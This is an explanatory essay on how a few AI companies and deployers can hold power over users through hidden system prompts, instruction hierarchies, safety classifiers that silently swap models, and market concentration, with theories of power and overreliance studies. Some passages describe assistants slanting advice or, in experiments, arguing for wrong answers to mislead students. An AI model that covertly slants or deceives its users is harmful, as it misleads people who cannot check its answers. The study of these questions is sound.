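# Power concentration through AI systems that users operate without understanding them: mechanisms and evidence

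## How a widely used AI system is controlled, and by whom

Power concentration through AI systems is the prospect that a small number of people who build and run systems that very many others rely on will come to decide what those others read, what they get and, in some cases, what they do. A few companies run the chat assistants that most people use. Hardly any of their customers could find out how the company trained the system, which standing instructions it runs under, or whether it still works as it did last month. How much power this gives the companies is disputed. People also drive cars and take medicines they do not understand, users can easily switch to rival assistants, the law binds the sellers, and anyone can download some models for free and run them on their own machines.

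This section distinguishes four roles. The designer decides what to train a model to do and how it should behave. The operator runs the finished system and can change or withdraw it. A deployer is a business that builds its own product on another organisation's model. The user is the person or organisation that works through an interface and has no part in building the system behind it. One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI, the American company behind the assistant ChatGPT, designs and operates its models, and within ChatGPT it often acts as the deployer too. A ministry that buys an assistant for its staff is a user, but it becomes an operator if it runs its own model.

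### One question, from the screen to the answer

A woman might ask the help assistant on her pension company's website whether she should move her savings to another provider. The pension company rents the assistant's model from an AI company through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and puts its own name on the chat window. She is the user, the pension company is the deployer, and the AI company is both designer and operator.

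The pension company's software puts a system prompt before her question. The prompt contains standing instructions, in ordinary language, about which products to discuss and what tone to take, and it may include a rule against comparing the firm's charges with a rival's. Someone at the company can rewrite it in a minute, and the new version applies to the next question. She would not see the prompt or any change to it, though she might notice if the answers changed enough.

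The AI company can add its own instructions, which take priority over the deployer's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, reserves one class of message for OpenAI alone. These messages can vary the rules by product or by the user's age, and deployers (which OpenAI calls developers) may not know that the messages exist or what they contain. The pension company, like its customer, may therefore not know all the instructions the system follows.

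OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions its models receive, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails. OpenAI's root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. Most are prohibitions, for instance on conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe or directly injure people. Below them, in order, are OpenAI's system-level rules, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that even a hint can override. For example, a user who asks for an answer in the voice of a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) dates the last two editions to 18 August and 29 October 2026, ten weeks apart. The October edition keeps the ranking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI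 still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications inside them, and users direct the model's work inside both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old.

Suppose a deployer has told the model to discuss only the deployer's own funds, and a woman with a pension asks for a view of the whole market. A model that ranks the deployer's instructions above the user's will follow the deployer. OpenAI defends the wide latitude it gives deployers by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose out in an open market. That seems right for rules that users notice, such as a flat refusal to discuss a subject. It is a weaker defence where an instruction only slants the answer, because users who don't notice the slant won't switch to a competitor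 over it.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI repeats its commitment never to use system messages in its own consumer products to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says that it intends to optimise answers in those products for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Users have to take this on trust because they do not ordinarily see the system messages.

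Classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and suspect, may screen the assembled text before it reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes the set-up around Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The classifiers checked every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on an option to retry with Opus.

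Anthropic could retune these classifiers at any time. Users can easily see a refusal, but the substitution was much harder to spot. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log event rather than in the text of the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had been grading.

How much of this a user ran into depended heavily on the subject. A question about pensions, for example, would presumably not have been flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives two scores for Fable 5 from Vals AI, a testing company, one with Opus filling in for it and one with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.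 An average across all tasks would therefore have hidden nearly all of the classifiers' effect on people who work in the flagged fields.

The operator decides which model runs under a product name, and safety is only one of its reasons for routing requests. It may also send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. It can change the routing rule for every user immediately without changing the name on the screen. The deployer has a cruder version of this power. The pension company, for example, can replace one supplier's model with another's overnight and keep the same chat window.

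A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with the incoming text to produce the next piece of text. The designer sets the weights in stages. Pre-training, which typically takes months for a large model, adjusts them until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. This gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its manner, its values and what it refuses to do. The woman cannot change any of this, and the pension company can do so only through whatever customisation the AI company sells.

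Weights are the slowest part of the system to change. OpenAI usually aims to write its Model Spec between zero and three months ahead of how its models behave, which gives a rough idea of how long behaviour takes to catch up with a decision. Once a new version is ready, swapping it in can be as quick as any other change of routing, and the user learns of it from an announcement or from the answers. Weights also give the designer the least exact control, so an operator that can alter a system whenever it likes does not always get the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec: training lags behind the text, it can teach the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports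 that the company repeated in October 2026 that current models do not yet fully match the document.

The October revision relies more on the model's trained judgement. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not explicitly address. This may well produce better answers, but outsiders can check less of a model's conduct against written rules, because more of it depends on dispositions that the designer trained in.

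Further classifiers can check the model's reply and let it pass, cut it short or replace it with a refusal. The operator can adjust them as quickly as the input classifiers. A user can see that an answer is missing, but she would struggle to tell whether a filter removed it or the model itself declined. Some OpenAI models also write out hidden reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI shows users and deployers at most a summary of it, partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. In very long conversations, ChatGPT also trims the history to fit the model's context window, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

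Last, the operator keeps a record. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it retain prompts and outputs for 30 days. The operator chooses the retention period, within what the law and its contracts allow. Users can find the period in the terms, but they cannot see who reads the log or what those readers learn from it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over the questions. The log also lets an operator compare many answers from before and after a change, whereas a user has only her own conversation to examine.

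### Hosted models and downloaded ones

All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on the operator's computers and which everybody else reaches over the internet. Some designers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. If the pension company runs such an open-weight model on its own machines, its copy stays the same unless the company changes it. The designer cannot change that copy, withdraw it or read its logs. The pension company is now the operator, and it writes every instruction, chooses which filters to use, if any, and keeps the log. It can also train the weights further if it has the skill and the hardware.

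Someone who holds a copy of the model file can easily check whether it has changed by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it with last year's. If the two match, every number in the model is the same. Users of a hosted model have no comparable check. They can send the same questions again and compare the answers, but assistants commonly generate words partly at random, so a small difference is only weak evidence that the model has changed.

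The downloaded file does not change on its own, but it is still unintelligible because it consists of billions of numbers. It also contains whatever the designer trained into the model. Many businesses that choose an open-weight model rent it from a cloud company, which is then the operator and can filter, reroute or replace the model as it could any other. Very little changes for the woman on the website, because the ability to alter the assistant has moved from the AI company to the pension company or its host, not to her.

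### How many people this touches

OpenAI said at its developer conference at the end of September 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The company's earlier figures, collected in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), were 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Other assistants are in roughly the same range. Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion a month for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable, because somebody who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones.

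The companies supply all these numbers themselves, and the numbers measure reach, so a person who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as a person who runs a business on the assistant. Reach still matters for control because a company can change a hosted assistant for all its users from one place. If OpenAI edits ChatGPT's standing instructions for everyone, the edit reaches over a billion people within a week.

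Businesses are harder to count. OpenAI said 2.5 million businesses use its products, according to Sina, up from the more than two million that CTV News had reported earlier. That figure covers only one seller's customers, so it doesn't show what share of firms use AI, and it counts a bank the same as a corner shop. Some of those businesses are deployers with customers of their own, and ChatGPT's weekly total leaves out people who use an OpenAI model under another company's name, as the woman with the pension might.

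OpenAI now also sells agents called dots, which act without a prompt. They monitor a user's connected email and calendar, browse websites and, with permission, sign in to accounts, though the user confirms every payment. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces. With such agents, an instruction or routing rule can affect what happens in a user's accounts as well as the text the user reads.

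Someone who can change a system does not necessarily have power over the people who use it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The woman may control her conversation and get sound advice from it without any say over the instructions that frame it. Her pension company writes those instructions but cannot stop the AI company from replacing a hosted model. The AI company can replace the model but cannot be sure how the new one will behave, and a government may be able to give the AI company orders. Which of these kinds of control lets the deployer, the AI company, one executive inside it, or the state determine what users do, believe or get, even against their will?

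## What power over others is, and why market share does not measure it

Many modern discussions of power start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition. In the translation that Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes, power is the chance of one or more people to realise their will "even against the resistance of others". Because power is a chance, it comes in degrees, and someone can have it even if nobody resists.

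The pension company whose website assistant runs on a rented model wants to keep its customers' savings, and it has forbidden the assistant to compare its charges with a rival's. When a customer asks for that comparison, she doesn't get it, so the company's will has prevailed over hers on that small point. This may not matter much, since she can look up the charges elsewhere, but Weber's definition offers no way to work out how much it matters.

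### From Dahl's measure to Pettit's unused power

The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn when most of it would have gone straight does have power over the drivers.

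Dahl writes the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does nothing. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 percent, so M is 0.98.

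Suppose, in the pension case, that 70 of every 100 customers who ask about moving their savings stay when the assistant compares charges freely, and that 82 stay when the company forbids the comparison. The company's power over that choice from forbidding the comparison is the difference between the two rates, 0.12. The company could measure this quite easily by randomly assigning customers to the two versions of its system prompt. A single customer couldn't, because she would see the effect of only one version.

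Dahl also requires that A's act come before B's response, which often settles who is influencing whom. If an AI company makes its assistant blunter after thousands of users have asked for bluntness, the users have influenced the company.

M does not depend on what A intended, and it can be negative. In Dahl's example, a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. Dahl was willing to call this negative power, though he conceded that people don't ordinarily think of it as power. An assistant that praises the company's funds too eagerly might likewise drive customers away. An accidental change in a model could also shift what a great many users do. M would measure that shift, but nobody's will would have prevailed in Weber's sense.

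Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, also American political scientists, objected in 1962 that researchers who studied only open decisions were missing one "face" of power. People can also use power to confine decisions to safe issues and keep awkward questions from coming up, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. The pension company could let its assistant answer every question about charges honestly but instruct it never to raise the subject of moving to another provider. A customer who asks how to increase her contributions would then get good help but no hint that a rival charges half as much. She would have no complaint, so an observer would find no conflict to study.

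It is hard to say who is responsible for something that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in how a community arranges its affairs. The same problem arises when an assistant doesn't mention transfers. The company may have instructed it not to, or its training texts may seldom mention them. Only an instruction would clearly be an exercise of power over the customer, and she can't see the system prompt, which might show whether there was one.

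Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that A may exercise power over B by shaping what B wants, which leaves B with nothing to resist. Over several years, the assistant might describe switching as risky and staying as prudent, until the customer sincerely prefers to stay. Dahl's formula could cover this case, since it doesn't limit how A produces the response. But Lukes wanted to identify the cases in which A's influence works against B's interests, and to do that, an observer needs a standard for B's interests that is independent of what B now says she wants.

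There is a rough standard for judging pension advice, because a saver who pays 1 percent a year for a fund she could hold elsewhere for 0.4 percent will retire poorer. There is usually no comparable standard for political or religious opinions, so it is harder to show that an assistant has misled someone rather than persuaded her. Mainstream economics mostly avoids this problem by taking people's preferences as given, and measures of market power rest on the same assumption.

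The philosopher Philip Pettit argues, most famously in *Republicanism* (1997), that power matters even when its holder does not use it. On his account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will and nothing forces him to respect the other's interests. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all day, but the master can still interfere whenever he chooses. Similarly, even if the pension company's instructions are fair and the AI company has never altered the model to anyone's disadvantage, either company could change the assistant tomorrow. Dahl's formula covers this case too, because it concerns what would happen if A acted, but a researcher who has never seen A act has no data from which to estimate p₁.

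In Pettit's account, a power does not dominate people if the law restrains it or if they can effectively contest it. Any strong passer-by could knock someone down, but the law restrains the passer-by, so the account does not make domination far too common. It therefore matters whether a regulator could punish the pension company for slanted advice, and whether the regulator would ever discover the slant.

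Drawing on all five accounts, we can define power over someone as the ability to determine what that person does, believes or gets, even against their will. Concentrated control exists when a small group can change the behaviour or availability of systems that many people depend on, without needing the users' consent. Like Pettit's domination, it is an ability, and it can exist for years without incident. It does not guarantee power over anyone, because users may ignore a change, work around it or leave.

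### Why nobody has a single score for power

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) try to make such comparisons systematic in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. They build on Dahl's terms to describe the power of any actor A over any actor B along six dimensions.

| Dimension | Meaning | The pension company (A) and its customer (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources A can draw on | The chat window, the customer's records, the right to write the system prompt |
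| Means | How A uses those resources on B | An instruction against comparing charges |
| Scope | Which of B's actions or attitudes A can affect | Whether she moves her savings, but probably not how she votes |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each response | 12 percentage points in the made-up example |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | A minute's editing and some risk of trouble with a regulator |
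| Cost to B | What it costs B to refuse | An evening with the fee tables, or an adviser's bill |

Hosted AI may differ most from older ways of influencing customers in its cost to A. A company that wants its sales staff to steer people away from a rival has to train them, and some will refuse or tell others. Editing a system prompt takes about the same work whether ten customers use the assistant or ten million. Kim and colleagues count the Bs to account for the number of people affected.

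Kim and colleagues offer a framework but no scores. They propose that experts from industry, government, universities and civil society choose the indicators through repeated anonymous questionnaires (the Delphi method), with a summary of the group's views after each round. Until someone does this, the index can't serve as evidence that AI companies' power has grown. Kim and colleagues do think the technology sector is gaining power relative to everyone else, and they cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in bases of power. Dahl thought researchers could use bases and means to compare power only so far as these support inferences about how people respond, and inferring responses from investment takes many steps.

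Kim and colleagues also restrict the index to episodic power, meaning power that an actor exercises, and leave out capacities that an actor has but does not use. This keeps measurement manageable, but an operator that could change the assistant a billion people use, and has so far not misused that ability, would presumably get a low score for degree. Pettit would say that this unused capacity is the main thing the index should measure.

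They also do not think that one number could describe a company's total power, and Dahl had already explained why. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the people who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought nobody could say who had more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. The same problem arises in comparing a pension company that shifts a million customers' decisions by 12 points with an AI company that shifts a billion users' opinion of some politician by half a point.

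The extreme end is somewhat easier to mark out. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions:

1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
2. The holders use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The arrangement becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

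Unequal access to the best models or to chips could satisfy the acquisition condition. They list AI-assisted coups, mass surveillance, the displacement of labour income and control over the information people see as possible means of disempowerment. Entrenchment might follow if AI systems did the jobs of officials, soldiers and workers, because a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

This definition is very demanding. A pension company with a slanted assistant falls far short of it, as does an AI company that quietly favours its own products, though both may have real power over their users. The entrenchment condition is also hard to apply in time to be useful, because people mostly have to try reversing an arrangement to learn whether they can, and until then observers have only forecasts. The definition probably works best as a list of what to watch for, and Stead and Hobbs want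 it to help identify points for intervention.

### Market power and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities have well-developed tools for assessing a narrower kind of power called market power, which is a seller's ability to raise prices or lower quality profitably because buyers lack good alternatives. A company has little market power if raising its price by 10% would drive away so many customers that it lost money. Market power is a form of power over others because it determines what buyers get for their money.

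Analysts often begin with market concentration, the degree to which a few sellers account for most of the sales, because shares are easier to observe than the ability to raise prices. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares, which gives large sellers extra weight. It runs from near 0 to 10,000, when one seller has the whole market. A seller with half the market adds 2,500, while five sellers with a tenth each add 500 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the United States agencies have lowered the threshold for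 a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

Carl Shapiro argues, as Akimitsu recounts, that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power by itself, because a market may become more concentrated when efficient firms win customers from worse ones, which is how competition should work. Measured concentration also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market. One study that Akimitsu cites found that product-market concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Another, which used narrowly defined product markets, found that the median concentration index declined between 1994 and 2019.

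A high index may not even lead to high prices for the final product. Akimitsu shows that, for small changes, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If a metal made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10 percent rise in the metal's price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.01 percent. The danger with such an input is that a monopolist stops selling it.

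These doubts concern whether market share measures market power. Going from market power to power over what users do and believe requires a further inference, and a simple calculation shows how wrong that inference can be.

If ten assistants each have a tenth of all users, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 10 × 10² = 1,000, and someone who looked only at the brands would see little to worry about. But if six of the ten run on one developer's model, three on a second developer's and one on a third's, the shares by underlying model are 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the HHI is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. If all three developers also rent their computers from the same cloud company, the HHI at that layer is 100² = 10,000, even though the users, brands and prices are the same in all three calculations.

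The three figures describe companies with different kinds of power. Each of the ten brands can rewrite the model's instructions for its own tenth of the users. The developer with six brands can change the answers that 60 percent of users get by releasing a retrained model. The cloud company could cut off every user, but it is badly placed to change a particular model's answers about pensions. The cloud's index of 10,000 therefore doesn't show that the cloud company has more control over the answers than the developer.

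The HHI can also rank cases within a layer in the wrong order. If two developers each had half the users, the index would rise from 4,600 to 5,000, but the most users one developer could reach alone would fall from 60 percent to 50. For someone worried about a single decision affecting very many people, the largest share is more useful than the HHI.

Market share also does not measure users' dependence, which is what they would lose if access ended and they turned to the best alternative. If the six brands could switch to another model overnight, their developer would have to be careful how it treated them, even with a 60 percent share. If they had spent a year fitting their products around its model, they would probably tolerate much worse treatment, though the developer's share would be the same.

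Market share can also overstate power over others. If one company were the world's only seller of AI models and sold them only as open weights, the market's HHI would be 10,000, the maximum. The company might have enormous market power, since it could charge what it liked for the next version or let its quality decline. But it could not change the copies its customers already held, so a new decision about how the model behaves would affect only the buyers who chose to install the new version.

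Market share is still relevant to control. If a hundred independent companies each ran their own model on their own machines for 1 percent of users, each could change its users' assistant overnight, but no small group could change most people's assistants unless the companies colluded or a government gave them all the same order. Low shares at every layer are therefore good evidence against concentrated control, but if one company has a high share at any layer, that is a reason to ask what it can change.

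Market share also fails to capture power over what buyers want, whichever layer is measured. Under the theory behind these measures, economists take buyers' preferences as given and ask whether sellers compete to satisfy them. But suppose, as in the kind of case Lukes had in mind, that an assistant gradually persuades its users that they want what its operator sells. The users stay, pay willingly and report that they are satisfied. An economist would find it hard to tell this apart from a company winning customers by serving them well.

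### What measurements of the AI industry show

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for successive stages of AI production, using figures as of July 2026. Usage of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud infrastructure 1,410, both below the 1,800 threshold. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and that stage scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, scored 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of it. The machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about concentration focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry.

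This seems right as a claim about supply, and a failure at ASML or TSMC would do a lot of damage. Control over what assistants tell people follows roughly the opposite pattern. ASML could slow the whole industry by refusing to sell its next machine, but it cannot alter an answer. Answers can be altered by the companies that run the models and write their instructions, and this is where the measured HHI is lowest.

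The figure of 1,150 is also the least reliable of the set. It comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many different models, where the largest provider had a 19 percent share. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity there, which is very unlikely to be typical of the public, given how many people use ChatGPT. Akimitsu calls the number a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform. The figure might well be much higher if it were based on how many people use each consumer assistant.

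Whether the index is calculated by developer or by country matters at least as much. The HHI based on the number of frontier models each developer produced was only about 490 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 48 percent of that year's models and American ones 41 percent, and those two shares alone give a country-level index of about 4,000. The developer-level index is the one to use for concerns about a chief executive, and the country-level index for concerns about a government that can give orders to every developer on its territory.

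All these figures treat each stage as a separate market, but the worked example depended on the links between stages, namely which brand runs on which model and which model runs on which cloud. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to chart such links from public documents. They began with 36 model providers and searched Google for each one's partnerships and deals, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. In a hand check of 50 extracted relationships, 45 were right on every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

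The concentration measures are based on each company's share of the established ties between companies. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality and would be 0 if all companies had the same number of ties and 1 if one company had them all. The HHI is converted here to the usual scale.

| Ties | Companies | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 200 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 120 |
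| Supply of goods, services or access | 1,705 | 0.831 | 250 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 540 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 260 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 360 |

Cen and colleagues describe the network as highly concentrated, most of all in hardware and models, and the top tenth of companies hold 80 percent of the ties. Yet the HHI in every row is far below 1,800. These findings don't really conflict, because the map is based on counts of relationships, not revenue. The HHI values therefore can't meaningfully be compared with a threshold that the authorities set for shares of sales. Within a given month, a supply deal worth billions counts the same as a small one, and a tie counts again in each month it appears in the documents. The investment link between Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, appears in 48 separate months. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would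 show more concentration.

They report that concentration is rising even as more companies join the network, but their measures conflict. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share rose after a dip in 2023. However, they also list the reciprocal of the HHI as rising, which by their own definition means a more equal distribution. A likely explanation is that hundreds of small firms with one or two ties each have entered. These firms raise the Gini coefficient because they add to the number of companies but hold very few ties, while the largest companies' shares of the total may shrink. If so, the network has become more unequal without ties becoming concentrated in fewer companies.

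The map is probably more useful for tracing particular links than for its totals. It shows, for example, that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A table of market shares could count those clients as IBM's alone. The map also shows that ByteDance has accessed OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, meaning how much they supply others rather than buy from them. Among suppliers and buyers of models, Amazon and Anthropic were near the top and the US military and federal agencies near the bottom.

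The links show who supplies whom, but not whether the buyer could easily switch suppliers or what the supplier may change without asking. The map also leaves out any deal that nobody has written about publicly, so it could miss a pension company that rents the model behind its assistant.

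## When a user's lack of understanding gives someone else power

A user's ignorance of how an AI system works starts to matter if somebody else knows something about the system that she doesn't, and can use it. Ignorance alone doesn't give anyone power over her. People depend every day on things they can't explain. Most drivers don't know how anti-lock brakes work. Bayer sold aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and nobody gained power over patients because the mechanism was unknown. Similarly, a woman who asks her pension company's assistant about moving her savings isn't in anybody's power merely because she can't explain how a language model works.

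### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons why a machine-learning system may be opaque. A company or government may keep the system's workings secret. The people it affects may lack the technical skill to read the code or the documents. Or the system may be so large and complicated that even the experts who built it can't explain its answers.

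All three apply to the pension assistant. The pension company keeps its system prompt secret. The AI company publishes technical documents that the customer could download but probably couldn't understand. No one understands the weights, including the engineers who trained them. Secrecy gives the pension company an advantage over the customer, because the company knows what its own prompt says. A gap in skill does too, although a bank can narrow it by hiring an expert and a saver mostly can't. Complexity gives the company no advantage, because it understands the weights no better than the customer does.

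An asymmetry of understanding exists when an operator knows, or can find out, something about a system that its users cannot. One hypothesis is that only this asymmetry directly gives the operator power through the system's answers. For example, an operator that wants savers to stay has to know, at least roughly, which change to the assistant will make them stay. Ignorance that it shares with the savers doesn't help it choose that change.

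A company can gain power over its customers through a model whose effects nobody can predict. Suppose the AI company releases a retrained model, and 76 of every 100 savers who ask about leaving now stay, up from 70. Nobody planned this or can explain it, and at first nobody's will has prevailed over anyone else's. But the pension company keeps records of transfers, notices the rise within a few months, and asks its supplier to leave the new model in place. From then on, it is getting what it wants from its customers. It can choose the model for its effect without understanding the cause, just as farmers bred cows for milk long before anyone knew about genes.

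So the claim survives with a correction: the operator needs to know what a change does to users, and it can do without knowing how. It can try several versions and keep the one that pays. Where an effect is too slow or too diffuse to measure, such as a drift in users' political opinions over ten years, the operator can't select for it and has much less power to aim, though it may still do harm. (Switching a system off is different again, since that takes no understanding at all.)

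An operator can benefit indirectly when nobody can fully explain a model's answers, because a deliberate slant is then easy to pass off as an accident. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students talk to an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for wrong answers. Afterwards the students rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how likely it was that the assistant had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. Students who had used the consistently wrong assistant rated error at 5.7 and deception at 5.9, which suggests they knew something was wrong but could not tell whether it was deliberate.

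### The argument in four premises

The case that a user's ignorance gives someone else power can be put like this:

1. Users act on what the system tells them or does for them.
2. They cannot check it at a reasonable cost.
3. Someone else can alter the system to serve a purpose of their own.
4. Nobody would find the alteration and punish it in time.

If all four premises hold, the other party can determine what users do, believe or get. Users wouldn't object, because they wouldn't know there was anything to object to. The fourth premise usually fails for aspirin. A manufacturer could change what goes into the tablets, but regulators inspect factories, and doctors would report the consequences.

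Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. Opacity and the lack of review correspond roughly to the second and fourth premises. The main difference is replaceability, which the four premises leave out. Being able to switch providers does little for a saver who hasn't noticed that the advice is slanted, but it matters far more when the provider treats people badly in the open, for example by raising its price or refusing service. Marciniak bases this argument on a review of law and case studies, and nobody has measured whether harm is greatest when all four of Marciniak's conditions are met.

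### How often people accept wrong answers

The first premise has the most experimental evidence. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a wrong output from an AI system or delegates a decision to it when they shouldn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

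Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. Participants could choose to consult a chat assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. People working alone got about 46 percent of the puzzles right. Accuracy was 71 percent when the assistant was right and roughly 31 percent when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive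 Education (2026) describes as uncritically accepting AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning.

The 79.8 percent covers only the questions on which people chose to open the chat. Those were presumably the questions they found hardest, so the figure probably overstates how often people in general would accept a wrong answer.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed the questions with an assistant by text, and others saw only a one-line hint. The advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong, and half the students learned the correct answer after each one. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent,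 and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the students who had conversations switched to the wrong answer.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students learned to discount the bad assistant only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the gap between 38 and 48 percent is small enough to be chance. Hints that gave no reasons persuaded only 17 percent overall, compared with 42 percent for conversations, so much of the effect came from the assistant's ability to argue.

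When students felt unsure about the fifth question, they switched to the assistant's answer far more often. Without feedback, 89 percent switched even though the assistant had been wrong on all four previous questions. With feedback, 61 percent switched, though Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance on questions like these.

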